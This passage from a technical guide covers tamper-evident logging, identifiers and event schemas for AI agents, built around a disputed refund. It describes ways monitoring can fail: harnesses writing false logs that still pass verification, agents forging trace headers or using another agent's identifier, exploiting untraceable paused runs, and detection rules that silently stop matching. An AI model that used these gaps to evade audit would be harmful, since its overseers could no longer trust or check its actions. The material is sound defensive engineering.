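A blockchain is only one place to put a checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Where two companies already agree on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. They argue for a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

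The model provider may already hold a useful outside copy of the model call records. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's records of all 708 model calls in their final set of runs, and every record matched their ledger byte for byte. An operator who later changed the ledger would have to explain why it no longer matched the provider's records.

### Proving that one event is among a million

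The account owner may want proof that the log contains a particular refund event without reading everyone else's. With a simple hash chain, the company would have to supply data covering everything between that event and the next checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records, which can be drawn like this:

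```
                root
              /      \
          h_12        h_34
         /    \      /    \
       h_1    h_2  h_3    h_4
        |      |    |      |
       e_1    e_2  e_3    e_4
```

Here, h_1 to h_4 are hashes of the individual events, unlike the values in the chain. h_12 combines h_1 and h_2, and h_34 combines h_3 and h_4. The root combines h_12 and h_34 and serves as the checkpoint.

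To prove that e_3 is in the log, the company gives the account owner that event and two hashes, h_4 and h_12. The owner then:

1. hashes e_3 to get h_3;
2. combines h_3 with h_4 to get h_34;
3. combines h_12 with h_34 to get the root;
4. compares the result with the root that the auditor holds.

If the event has changed, the roots won't match. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million events needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

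*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapts the Merkle tree for logs whose operator need not be trusted. They report that proving an event is in a log of 80 million events takes 3 KB, compared with as much as 800 MB for a classic hash chain. Their design also produces a short proof that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version, in the same order. *RFC 9162* standardises both types of proof for public logs of website certificates.

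Neither proof helps unless someone requests it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows that a new event won't be audited can change it undetected. Verifiers also have to compare the checkpoints they receive, because the operator could give each of them a different one. If a log has hourly checkpoints but is audited only quarterly, tampering might go unnoticed for months.

### Intact logs that are false or incomplete

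Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the record since it was written. An intact log can still be incomplete, because relevant events are missing, or untrue, because its entries don't match what happened. For example, if a bug makes the harness write "approved" beside every refund, a hash chain will preserve the error.

Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and making the harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the separate ledger exposed the falsification every time.

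Because of omissions like these, a claim of full logging needs an independent record, as Zhao et al. proved. If the company leaves a forbidden action out of its log, its signatures, its chain and even an outside checkpoint of the submitted entries all remain valid, as if the action had never happened.

The outside checkpoint still helps here because it fixes the company's account of events at a particular time. If the company omitted the $420 refund that day, it can't add an approved version unnoticed after the customer complains.

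### Noticing when records stop

The harness can number the events in each run sequentially, so that a log that jumps from 41 to 43 shows that an event is missing. A final event with the total count also makes it possible to detect that the end of the log is missing. But if the harness never creates an entry for an action, it won't skip a number, and an attacker who controls the harness can renumber the remaining events.

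A heartbeat is a regular message that confirms a recorder is still running, even when there is nothing to report. Without one, an hour with no refunds looks the same as an hour when logging failed. CloudTrail has a version of this for its own log files. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service delivers a signed digest every hour, containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. If there was no activity, it delivers an empty digest.

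The regular schedule helps reveal when the end of the record is missing. Someone could delete the last three digests without breaking the chain between the earlier ones, but a verifier who expects one every hour would notice. A separate monitoring system should raise an alert when a digest is late, because a failed logger can't be relied on to report its own failure.

Gaps in CloudTrail digests can have different causes. If a company turns off log validation on January 2 and re-enables it on January 10, AWS creates no digests for the log files delivered in between. The first new digest has no link to an earlier one, so an investigator can see where the gap ends. But a storage permission error can also stop digests from arriving, and late digests may arrive out of order and make the chain look broken for a while. AWS notes that its command-line validation tool checks only log files listed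 in a digest, so a "valid" result doesn't cover the period from January 2 to January 10.

Heartbeats have a similar weakness. The refund company's logger could send one every minute while a new version of the harness silently fails to log refunds. An alert based on volume might detect that refund events had fallen to zero, but it would probably miss a single unlogged refund on a busy day. The company could find that refund by comparing the log with the payment ledger, as long as the refund went through the ledger. If the agent can also issue gift cards through another system, the company needs that system's records too.

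### What the protection costs

The cryptography adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event with their full system, compared with about 20 microseconds for a plain log. At that median, recording a hundred events would add less than a hundredth of a second to the refund run, which lasted 62 seconds. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

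About one event in 100 took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system was closing a batch and signing a checkpoint, which it can do in the background. These figures come from artificial workloads on one computer and don't include sending records over a network, which could easily take longer than the hashing.

More frequent checkpoints leave less time for undetected changes but cost more. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of recent history exposed, and one every 1,000 events leaves up to about 17 minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that checkpointing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. These estimates depend heavily on fees and currency prices.

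If the harness waits for the log store to confirm an entry before it sends a refund, a logging failure stops all refunds. If it sends refunds without waiting, some payments may have no record. A sensible compromise is to require confirmation for refunds but let account lookups continue without it. The harness should also write one entry before it sends a refund and another when the result arrives, so that a crash in between leaves a request with no recorded result.

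Comparing records takes the most continuing work. Dai and colleagues needed only 15 to 26 lines of code per format to split a log into comparable items, but each format also needed its own list of exceptions. A software update can make the code or the exceptions out of date, and someone has to investigate the mismatches. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

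The refund company should still start with that comparison. It already has a payment ledger, and a daily check could reveal missing or false refund entries that a hash chain would not expose. Next, it should move the harness log to append-only storage, and then lodge regular checkpoints with an outside auditor. It can leave operating-system records for later unless it lets the agent run code.

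## Assigning identifiers that join records across systems

The daily comparison of the harness log and the payment ledger works only if the company can tell which entries belong together. Unless both systems store the same identifier for the same refund, matching entries involves guesswork. A customer may open several chats, a chat may start several runs, and a run may try the same refund twice, so each chat, run and attempt also needs its own identifier.

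### What each identifier distinguishes

| Identifier | What it picks out | Who issues it, and when | Could the agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The person or account making the request | The sign-in system, at sign-in | Not if the harness takes it from the sign-in and ignores what the chat says |
| Principal | The person, service or agent whose authority covers an action | The server that grants permissions, with each grant | Not if the server signs the grant |
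| Agent | One deployed agent | The company's identity system, at deployment | No |
| Agent version | One combination of model, instructions, tools and harness | The release system, at each change | No |
| Session | One conversation | The chat service, at the first message | No |
| Run | One execution on one task, including pauses | The harness, before the first model call | No |
| Trace | One linked record of work | The first service that traces the request | Yes, if it can send its own network requests |
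| Span | One timed operation | The service doing the work, when it starts | Yes, if it can send its own telemetry |
| Tool call | One request by the model to use a tool | The harness or the model provider, when the request arrives | Sometimes, because some models write this value themselves |

The user and the principal are often the same, but the support agent might look up an account on the customer's authority and pay the refund on the company's. An agent that runs a nightly job has no user. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in layers: the user, the company that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool. A record with only a customer number doesn't show which principal authorized the payment.

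OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents, which are still in development, include identifiers for the agent, its version, the conversation and each model response. The conventions require the first three only when they apply or are available, and recommend the fourth. The response identifier is worth keeping anyway, because the company could use it to find the model provider's copy of a call.

An agent that can choose its own identifier can also use another agent's, as happened on the message board in July 2026. The harness should therefore fill in every identifier from its own records or from a signed credential, never from the model's output. If the model asks for a refund to customer 9000 while customer 8841 is signed in, the log should show 9000 in the request and 8841 as the user, so that an investigator can see the mismatch.

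Tool call identifiers also help with retries. If the harness sends a refund request and gets no answer, it can resend the request with the same identifier, and a payment service that checks for repeated identifiers will issue only one refund. Each attempt has its own span. If the model calls the refund tool again, the harness issues a new tool call identifier, so an investigator can distinguish one call sent twice from two separate calls.

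### How a trace identifier travels between services

Many tracing tools use a common format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines `traceparent`, a header that travels with a web request. When the harness in the refund run calls the payment service, it might send:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e90a4b25d4f3c8e6107d29ab3f5c8-e50f3a91c72b64d8-01
```

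The header has four parts, separated by hyphens:

- `00` is the version of the format;
- `7c1e90...` is the trace-id, 32 hexadecimal digits that stay the same throughout the trace (the refund trace shown earlier used a shortened form, 7c1e90);
- `e50f3a...` is the parent-id, 16 hexadecimal digits for the caller's current span, which here is e5, the refund call;
- `01` holds the flags. The only one in this version of the format, "sampled", means that the caller may have recorded trace data.

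The payment service keeps the trace-id, starts a span for its own work and records e5 as the parent. If it then calls a bank, it sends the same trace-id with its own span's ID as the new parent-id. A tracing tool can collect every span with that trace-id and rebuild the tree.

W3C requires any tracing tool that receives the header to send it on. A proxy that records nothing can pass it on unchanged, so the trace lacks the proxy's span but still connects the services on either side. An old service or a hand-written script may drop the header. The next service then receives no trace-id and creates a new one, as Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* describes for Dapr, a toolkit for connecting services. No error appears, and the investigator finds one trace that stops at the gateway and another that starts at the payment service, both of which look complete. A malformed header has the same effect.

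Sampling can also leave gaps. To save money, a company may record only one trace in 100. W3C treats the sampled flag as a recommendation that each service may ignore, so the harness and the payment service could record different requests. That may be acceptable for measuring speed, but refunds should be recorded regardless of the flag.

A trace-id doesn't prove where a request came from, because anyone who can send a request can choose the value. W3C warns that an attacker could forge colliding trace-ids and make the monitoring data unusable. The company should start a new trace when a request arrives from a customer's browser, even if the request already has a trace header. W3C allows such restarts but asks companies to minimize them. An agent that can run code could also forge a trace header from inside the company's network, so each service should record the caller's credential next to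 the trace-id.

W3C forbids personal information in Trace Context headers, so they can't carry customer numbers. A companion format, Baggage, can carry other properties, such as the run identifier. According to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), Baggage and the second version of Trace Context were still Candidate Recommendations in August 2025, not finished standards. W3C says the second version of Trace Context adds a flag for random trace-ids.

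### Sub-agents, queues and tool servers

Suppose the company splits the work between a support agent that talks to the customer and a payments agent that issues refunds. The payments agent needs its own agent and run identifiers, and its first event should also include the support agent's run identifier. The support agent's harness sends `traceparent` with the task, so the payments agent can continue the same trace, with its spans nested under the support agent's handoff span.

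A queue, where messages wait for another program to process them, needs more care. The web request ends once the message is in the queue, and its headers are lost unless the sender copies them into the message. A program that handles one refund at a time can read the copied header and continue the trace. One that sends the bank 50 refunds in a single batch can't continue all 50 traces, because a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry's format therefore provides span links, which are references from one span to another, often in a different trace. A span can have many links, so the batch would get its own trace, with a link to each of the 50 refunds.

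Agents often reach tools on separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, an open standard. Each MCP request has an identifier that matches it to its response, but this identifier cannot replace a trace-id. It may be a small number, such as the 1 in the protocol's example, so many connections could each have a request 1. One-way notifications must not have an identifier.

MCP messages can carry the trace context in `_meta`, a field for extra information. According to the code change *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, the July 28, 2026 version of the protocol reserves three names in that field: `traceparent`, `tracestate` (extra data for particular tracing tools) and `baggage`. The Model Context Protocol proposal notes that some software development kits already used these names. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding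 agents to code editors, would reserve the same three.

Reserving a name doesn't create a trace. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby kit passes the fields through unchanged, but developers must connect them to a tracing system themselves. A change to the Python kit that Kludex (2026) proposed adds the header to each outgoing request and creates a span on each side, but the kit still records nothing until someone configures a tracing system. The refund company should therefore send a test refund through each tool server and check that both sides show the same trace-id.

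### Runs that pause for days

Agent runs can outlast the web requests that tracing tools usually record. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour coding run and others that lasted several days. It also describes checkpoints where a run pauses until a person gives permission or more information.

When a run pauses for approval, it is safer to end the trace and start a new one when the run resumes. Tracing software usually sends a span only when it ends. Suppose a refund request arrives on Friday and nobody approves it until Monday. If the harness kept one span open all weekend, the span would be invisible until Monday, and a restart on Sunday could erase it.

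Before pausing on Friday, the harness saves the run identifier, the last span's trace-id and span identifier, and the identifier of the pending tool call. When it resumes on Monday, it loads them, keeps the same run identifier, and starts a new trace whose first span links to Friday's last span. The link only points backwards, so an investigator starting from Friday's trace has to search for the run identifier to find Monday's trace.

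The harness should also record the agent version and credential again, because the company may have released a new version over the weekend and Friday's credential should have expired. One run can therefore have two traces, two versions and two credentials, and someone who assumes the first version ran throughout could blame the wrong version.

A trace should generally continue when the next operation follows directly from one cause, especially if the caller is waiting for the answer. Starting a new trace and linking it to the earlier one works better after a long pause, when several causes lead to one operation, or when an outside request carries a trace-id the company doesn't trust.

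### A credential for each agent and each run

An agent identifier in a log is only a label unless the agent can prove that the identifier belongs to it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes giving each agent exactly one identifier, written as a web-style address such as `spiffe://shop.example/agents/support`, and short-lived credentials that tie the identifier to a cryptographic key. The paper calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" because they don't convey an identity, usually last a long time, and work for anyone who copies them.

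They also say the model must never have access to the credentials. The harness holds them, so a malicious web page can't cause the model to reveal them.

An agent's identifier may not identify the run. If a hundred runs of the support agent are active at once, they can all share the same identifier. The company can separate them by issuing each run a new credential with its own number and having the payment service record that number. The harness log shows which run received the credential, so the company can join the two records even if the payment service ignores trace headers. The service should log the credential's number or hash rather than the full credential, which anyone who can read the log might be able to use.

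### Recording who acted for whom

When the support agent passes a refund to the payments agent, the payment service receives a request from the payments agent. The record should also show that the payments agent was working for the support agent, and that the support agent was working for a customer.

OAuth, a widely used standard for letting software act for a user without their password, can record which agent acted for which user. An authorization server issues the software an access token, a credential that states what the software may do. In the access tokens that Kasselman and colleagues describe, `client_id` names the agent and `sub`, short for subject, names the user it acts for. Those two fields are enough for one agent, but they can't also identify a second.

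Another OAuth standard, RFC 8693, adds an actor claim, `act`, and a way to exchange one token for another. With these, the handover could work like this:

1. The authorization server gives the support agent a token with the customer as subject and the support agent as actor.
2. The support agent sends the refund task to the payments agent, together with that token.
3. The payments agent sends the authorization server the token it received and a second token that proves its own identity.
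4. The server checks that the payments agent may act here and issues a new token for use with the payment service.

The new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-8841",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  },
  "jti": "tok-5c21"
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, the payments agent, and the inner `act` names the agent that acted before it. `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `jti` is the token's ID. Under RFC 8693, the payment service uses only the subject and the current actor to decide whether to allow the request. The inner `act` is informational, but an investigator needs it to see where the task came from.

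RFC 8693 allows this nesting but does not require it. A server can also issue a token that names only the customer, which makes the payment look as if the customer made it directly. The company therefore has to configure its server to include the chain, and should also log each exchange on that server.

Tools should use the same method when they call another service. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding the agent's own token, because this increases the risk of theft. Forwarding it also makes the record inaccurate, since the payment service would log the agent as the caller when the request came from the tool.

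A delegation chain shows whose authority the agents used, but not whether they used it as intended. If a web page misled the support agent, the token would look the same. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep the record of who passed authority to whom separate from the record of where information came from. The token also can't show who was typing, because its subject is an account. That matters in the refund dispute, where someone else may have signed in as the account owner.

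### What the IETF drafts add, and where they stand

Kasselman and colleagues wrote their proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It defines no new protocol and mainly explains how to combine existing ones, but it also lists the minimum an audit event must record:

- the agent's identifier and the user or system it acts for;
- the resource or tool, the action requested and the authorization decision;
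- the time and an identifier for matching the event with other records;
- any risk assessment that affected the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause.

Zhao et al. point out that this list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A refund log could meet the minimum without recording the amount.

The proposal also recommends transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. Each token is valid for a single transaction and can include the amount and a unique transaction identifier. If the company issued a token for a $42 refund, nobody could use it to pay $420. Unlike a trace-id, the transaction identifier comes from a trusted issuer, so a join on it is much harder to forge.

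The work is still at an early stage. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted the Kasselman and colleagues draft and replaced it with its own, *AI Identity Management System*, which is a work in progress and creates no obligations. Several documents it relies on, including the group's identifier and credential formats, were also still drafts in mid-2026 (IETF, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*). A separate draft on agent identities, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), was due to expire on September 1.

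The refund company doesn't have to wait for these drafts, because RFC 8693 has been a published standard since 2020 and short-lived credentials are already widely used. But the company should expect field names and credential formats to change, and avoid building its whole log around one draft's wording.

### Joining records that share no identifier

Some systems will never store the company's identifiers. An investigator then has to match their records on whatever facts they have in common:

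| Match on | What it narrows the search to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Actions by whoever held it | Several runs may share it, or someone may have stolen it |
| Resource | Actions on the same card, account or file | One customer may receive two similar refunds |
| Request number | One request within a system or connection | Numbers can restart, and two systems may use the same one |
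| Time window | Actions at about the same moment | Busy periods contain many candidates, and clocks disagree |

Combining several fields gives a much stronger match than using one. In a constructed example, Zhao et al. join three logs of a single email. An authorization server records a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. The agent's entry names the approved permission, which connects it to the server's log. The gateway's entry has no such reference but matches on recipient, time and, most strongly, the hash of the attachment.

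Another email in the same case has no matching identifier, and the company has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao et al. call the result undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the missing log may have contained the approval.

The disputed $420 refund is more like this second email. Its trace has no amount or card, so the company can match it to the ledger only by credential and time. Suppose all the company's support agents share one key and issue a combined 60 refunds an hour. A window of 30 seconds on either side of the traced refund will contain, on average, one unrelated refund. If refunds arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one unrelated refund in that window is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

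If the harness had logged the amount, and one refund in 50 was for the same sum, the average would fall to 0.02 and the chance to about 2%. A separate credential for each run would remove all other runs' refunds from the search.

The company should accept an inferred match only when exactly one entry in each system fits, and should mark it as inferred so that later readers don't mistake a good guess for a recorded fact.

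### When clocks disagree

Narrowing the time window to two seconds on either side would also help. In the example, this lowers the chance of an unrelated refund from 63% to about 6%. But it could exclude the correct refund if the two systems' clocks differ by more than two seconds.

Clock error can also produce a wrong match that looks perfect. Suppose the ledger's clock is ten seconds slow, and two runs each refund $50 to the same card, at 10:00:00 and 10:00:10. The ledger records the payments at 09:59:50 and 10:00:00. A program that matches records by closest time will pair the first run with the second payment because their timestamps are identical. The second run and the first payment may then appear unmatched, although both records are complete.

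The company can measure the difference from refunds that share an exact identifier. If the ledger is consistently ten seconds behind on those, the company can correct for this before matching the others. It should also synchronise its clocks and record all times in UTC, so that a daylight-saving change doesn't cause a one-hour error. The log store can add the time it received each entry, which helps reveal a machine whose clock has drifted.

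Clock error matters even more when the order of events is in dispute. If one clock can be wrong by up to *a* seconds and the other by up to *b* seconds, the recorded times establish the order only when they are more than *a* + *b* seconds apart. For example, if the clocks can be wrong by up to two and three seconds, an approval recorded three seconds before a refund may have come after it, but one recorded ten seconds before must have come first.

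An identifier can sometimes show which of two events came first without relying on timestamps. If the refund request includes an unpredictable identifier that the approval system created at approval, the approval must have come first.

### The refund with its identifiers

If the company had assigned these identifiers before the disputed refund, its records might have looked like this:

```
run         r-20931       session s-5518
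agent       support-agent, version 4.2
user        customer-8841, from sign-in
credential  tok-81f0, issued for run r-20931
trace       7c1e90        span e5
tool call   tc-2          issue_refund

payment     p-77310       $420
            credential tok-81f0, reference tc-2
```

The last two lines come from the payment service. Many payment services store a reference that the caller can supply with the payment, so the company can use the tool call identifier as that reference. This joins the ledger entry to the run even if the service drops `traceparent`, and the credential number provides a second, separate match.

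The records would also help explain the 47 seconds before the refund. If the harness had blocked an earlier request, the log would contain a tc-1 with its own result. If the harness had sent the same request twice, there would be two spans for tc-2. Approvals and policy decisions can also refer to tc-2, which ties each of them to one proposed refund.

### How small join failures add up

To check a refund fully, the company might need four joins: from the run to the tool call, and from the tool call to the payment, the policy decision and the approval. Suppose each join finds the correct record 97% of the time. If failures are independent, the share of refunds with all four is:

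0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885

Of 1,000 refunds, about 885 would be fully linked and about 115 would lack at least one record. To link 97% of refunds fully, each join would have to succeed about 99.2% of the time.

Join failures are often not independent, because one fault can break several joins at once. Suppose each of four joins fails for 30 of 1,000 refunds. If the same 30 refunds fail all four joins, 970 (97%) are still fully linked. If no refund fails more than one join, 120 are incomplete and 880 (88%) are fully linked. The actual share lies between these two figures, and assuming independence gives an estimate near the lower one.

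But a higher total can hide a more serious problem. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 refunds exceed $200 and must wait for approval, and a fault in the code that resumes paused runs loses the run identifier in 30 of them. The company could report that 97% of its refunds are fully linked, although 75% of those that need approval are not. If failures were independent, only about five of the 40 would not be fully linked.

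The company should measure join success separately for large refunds, paused runs, each agent version and each tool server. It should also check a random sample of matches by hand, because a wrong match otherwise counts as a success. Groups with many failures need attention even when the overall success rate is high, since someone who discovers that resumed runs are hard to trace could deliberately use them to avoid detection.

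## Defining event schemas and changing them safely

Two records can share an identifier and still describe the same refund differently. For example, the refund company's harness might write `amount: 420`, in dollars, while the payment service writes `value: 42000`, in cents. Both records are correct, but a program that compares them will report a mismatch.

A schema settles such questions in advance. For refund events, the company has to agree on six things:

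| What the schema fixes | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `amount_minor` | A search misses records that call the amount `value` |
| Type | Whole number | As text, "90" sorts after "420" |
| Unit | Cents | A rule that looks for more than 20000 never matches 420 |
| Allowed values | `succeeded`, `failed`, `blocked` or `unknown` | One team writes `ok` and another `success`, so a count of either is too low |
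| Required fields | Every refund has an amount and a destination | Nobody can check the $200 limit |
| Meaning of an empty value | An empty approval field is an error, and `not_required` is a value | Empty could mean that the refund needed no approval, that nobody gave one, or that the harness lost it |

Investigators can often cope with a poor schema because they can ask the developers what an odd value means, but detection rules run unattended. If a field has an unexpected name or unit, a rule often finds no match, which is the same result as when there is no abuse.

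A field can also be present and still be useless. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a rule-based filter that chose which agent actions an AI model should review. In two harmful runs, the filter skipped the decisive click. The log identified the clicked element by number, without the text on the button or link, so no rule could determine what the click did.

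### A minimal catalogue of agent events

The refund company could describe its agent's work with eleven kinds of event:

| Event | When the responsible system writes it | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| `run.started` | Before the first model call | Agent version, user, session |
| `model.finished` | When a model call returns | Provider, model, response identifier, reason it stopped |
| `tool.requested` | When the model asks for a tool | Tool, arguments that determine the effect |
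| `policy.decided` | When the rule engine answers | Answer, rule version |
| `approval.recorded` | When a reviewer answers | Reviewer, answer |
| `tool.sent` | Just before the request leaves the harness | Attempt number, credential number |
| `tool.finished` | When a result arrives or the harness stops waiting | Outcome, the receiving service's reference |
| `verifier.finished` | When a check of the run or action ends | What it checked, verifier version, result |
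| `run.paused` | Before a wait | Reason, pending tool call |
| `run.resumed` | After a wait | Agent version, new credential number |
| `run.ended` | After the last step | Reason, number of events |

Every event also needs its own identifier, its type, the schema version, a UTC timestamp, the name of the system that wrote it, its sequence number within that system, and the run, trace and span identifiers. Events about the same tool call share that call's identifier.

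These events would show what happened during the 47-second gap in the disputed refund's log. If the harness had blocked a first attempt, the log would contain a `tool.requested` and a `policy.decided` for it, but no `tool.sent`. If a person had been reading the request, the log would show when they answered. `run.ended` also records why a run stopped, which reviewers lacked in July 2026, when many agents stopped at once and nobody could say why.

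By the time a tool call finishes, its events together must supply at least these fields:

| Field | Type or allowed values | The disputed refund |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Text | 1.0 |
| `run_id` | Text | r-20931 |
| `tool_call_id` | Text | tc-2 |
| `attempt` | Whole number, from 1 | 1 |
| `agent_version` | Text | 4.2 |
| `principal` | Text, from the credential | customer-8841 |
| `tool_name` | A name from the company's tool list | issue_refund |
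| `amount_minor`, `currency` | Whole number, currency code | 42000, USD |
| `destination` | Reference to a card or account | card-ref-58 |
| `outcome` | `succeeded`, `failed`, `blocked`, `unknown` | succeeded |

The amount, currency and destination apply only to tools that move money. An email tool would need recipients and a hash of each attachment instead. The company has to list the arguments that determine what each tool's action does, because a general rule to "log the arguments" doesn't specify their names or units.

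The value `unknown` covers a timeout. If the payment service doesn't answer, the money may still have moved, so a harness that writes `failed` would be recording a guess.

A log store should keep an event that breaks these rules, mark it invalid and alert the team that produced it. Discarding the event would turn a formatting error into a missing record.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

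The company can take some of these names from OpenTelemetry's conventions, which give each attribute of a span a name, a type and a requirement level. For a model call, only two attributes are always required, `gen_ai.operation.name` (such as `chat`) and `gen_ai.provider.name` (such as `openai`). Others, including the requested model, are required only if the information is available. The conventions recommend token counts, which measure how much text the model read and wrote. The prompt, the response and the system instructions are opt-in because they are likely to contain personal or confidential information.

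OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents add spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. Later versions split the invocation span into a client span, for an agent on a remote service, and an internal span, for an agent in the same process as its caller.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* registry defines attribute names for a tool's name, the tool call identifier, the arguments and the result. The arguments can have any structure, so one refund tool could report `amount` in dollars and another `value` in cents, and both would follow the conventions. The registry also has four attributes for verifier results: the name of the check, a score, a label and an explanation. The label exists because, as OpenTelemetry warns, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. The registry has no attribute for the verifier's version.

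A tool that reads the telemetry may need fields that the conventions don't always require. Honeycomb's monitoring software, for example, needs a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation name on agent spans to draw its timeline of an agent's work. The conventions don't always require the first two, so a team could follow the conventions and still find some of its spans missing from the timeline.

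### Still in development

Published accounts disagree about whether these conventions are finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) reported that the project stabilised them in June 2026. OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor, describes the core attributes for model calls as "Stable / Release Candidate".

The project's own repository supports neither account. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions on May 5. In early June, the repository's front page listed no releases and had "TODO" in place of the schema's address. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the repository still had no official release on August 21 and labelled the conventions "Development".

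The move itself may have caused some of the confusion. In June, OpenTelemetry removed the generative AI definitions from its core conventions in version 1.42.0 and marked the old copies as deprecated, which Wang explains was only because they had moved. Shah also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although OpenTelemetry had already replaced that name in version 1.37, according to Greptime's (2026) list of changes by version.

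The company can therefore use the conventions, but it should expect names to change and check the repository for a release before treating any of them as permanent. It should also check which page its developers are reading, because by September OpenTelemetry had replaced the old overview with a notice, *Moved*, saying that the project no longer maintained it there.

### Schemas built for security teams

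OpenTelemetry designed its conventions mainly to make telemetry from different software comparable. Security teams have other needs, and several schemas address them.

Microsoft publishes an agent event schema for Sentinel, its security monitoring product. A parser for each agent platform translates its events into the schema's common names, so analysts can search events from different platforms without learning each platform's format. The schema covers model calls, tool use, messages between agents and details of an agent's "thought process". The mandatory fields are the start and end times, an event count, the vendor and product, and the schema's name and version. The agent's identifier is only recommended and the tool's name is optional, so an event can be valid without identifying either.

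The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products a common format for events such as logins, file changes and calls to online services. AWS, Splunk and other companies launched it in 2022. An event can include the outcome of an authorization check and the policy that determined it, though the framework isn't specific to agents.

The minimum list in the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't assign field names, so two companies could both follow it and still need to translate between their logs.

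AgentTrace, the schema that Zhang and colleagues used in their tests, divides an agent's records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds the methods the agent ran and their outcomes. The cognitive surface holds its reasoning, plans and reflections, and the contextual surface holds the data it exchanged with outside resources. This division helps readers understand why an agent acted. But it has no separate place for authority, so a person's approval might appear as one more incoming message.

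| Schema | Main purpose | Approvals | Policy decisions | Verifier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry registry | Comparable telemetry across tools | No attribute | No attribute | Name, score, label, explanation |
| Microsoft Sentinel | Security searches across agent platforms | Only as additional data | Only as additional data | Only as additional data |
| OCSF | Exchange of events between security products | Probably needs an extension | Outcome and policy | Possibly as a compliance finding |
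| IETF draft | Minimum content of an audit event | Not listed | Decision, but no rule version | Not listed |
| AgentTrace | Analysis of agent behaviour | No separate surface | No separate surface | No separate surface |

To settle the refund dispute, the company would need to add its own approval fields to whichever of these schemas it adopts, and in most cases fields for policy decisions too.

### A renamed field and a silent rule

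Suppose the refund company allows its support agent to use models from only one provider, OpenAI. A detection rule checks every model call:

```
alert when gen_ai.system exists
       and gen_ai.system is not "openai"
```

The rule works until a developer wants the newer tool attributes. Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing software should keep writing the old attribute names by default, but developers can use the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting to make it write the newest names instead. A developer who does this to get the tool attributes also replaces `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` on every model call.

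The company's figures for the days on either side of the switch might be:

```
                               before     after
model calls                    20,000    20,000
calls the rule could check     20,000         0
alerts                              0         0
```

A dashboard that shows only alerts looks the same on both days. If the agent now sends customer data to another provider, the alert count stays at zero. The problem is visible in the middle row, so each rule should report how many events had the fields it needs.

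Dropping the first condition may not help. In SQL, a common query language, comparing a missing value with "openai" gives neither true nor false, so the query leaves the row out. Some other tools treat a missing value as different from "openai" and would raise 20,000 alerts, which would make the problem easy to notice.

A partial change is harder to notice. If only one of five services switches to the new names, the rule still raises an occasional alert and appears to work, but it misses every call from that service.

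Replacing the field name in the rule may not be enough either. In OpenTelemetry's registry, the old field identifies the company xAI as `xai`, and the new one as `x_ai`. A rule that looks for `xai` would still miss xAI's events after someone corrected the field name.

OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may not match the real provider, because many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format. Renaming the field can't fix this, so the company should also compare the server's address with an approved list to check where the data went.

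### Changing a schema without losing detections

Four precautions would have prevented this failure or exposed it quickly.

First, every event should have a schema version, which Microsoft makes a mandatory field. The version must change whenever the output does, including after a change of settings. The log store can then raise an alert when it receives a schema version that nobody has tested the rules against. The software version alone would not have shown the change in the example, because the developer changed the names without updating it.

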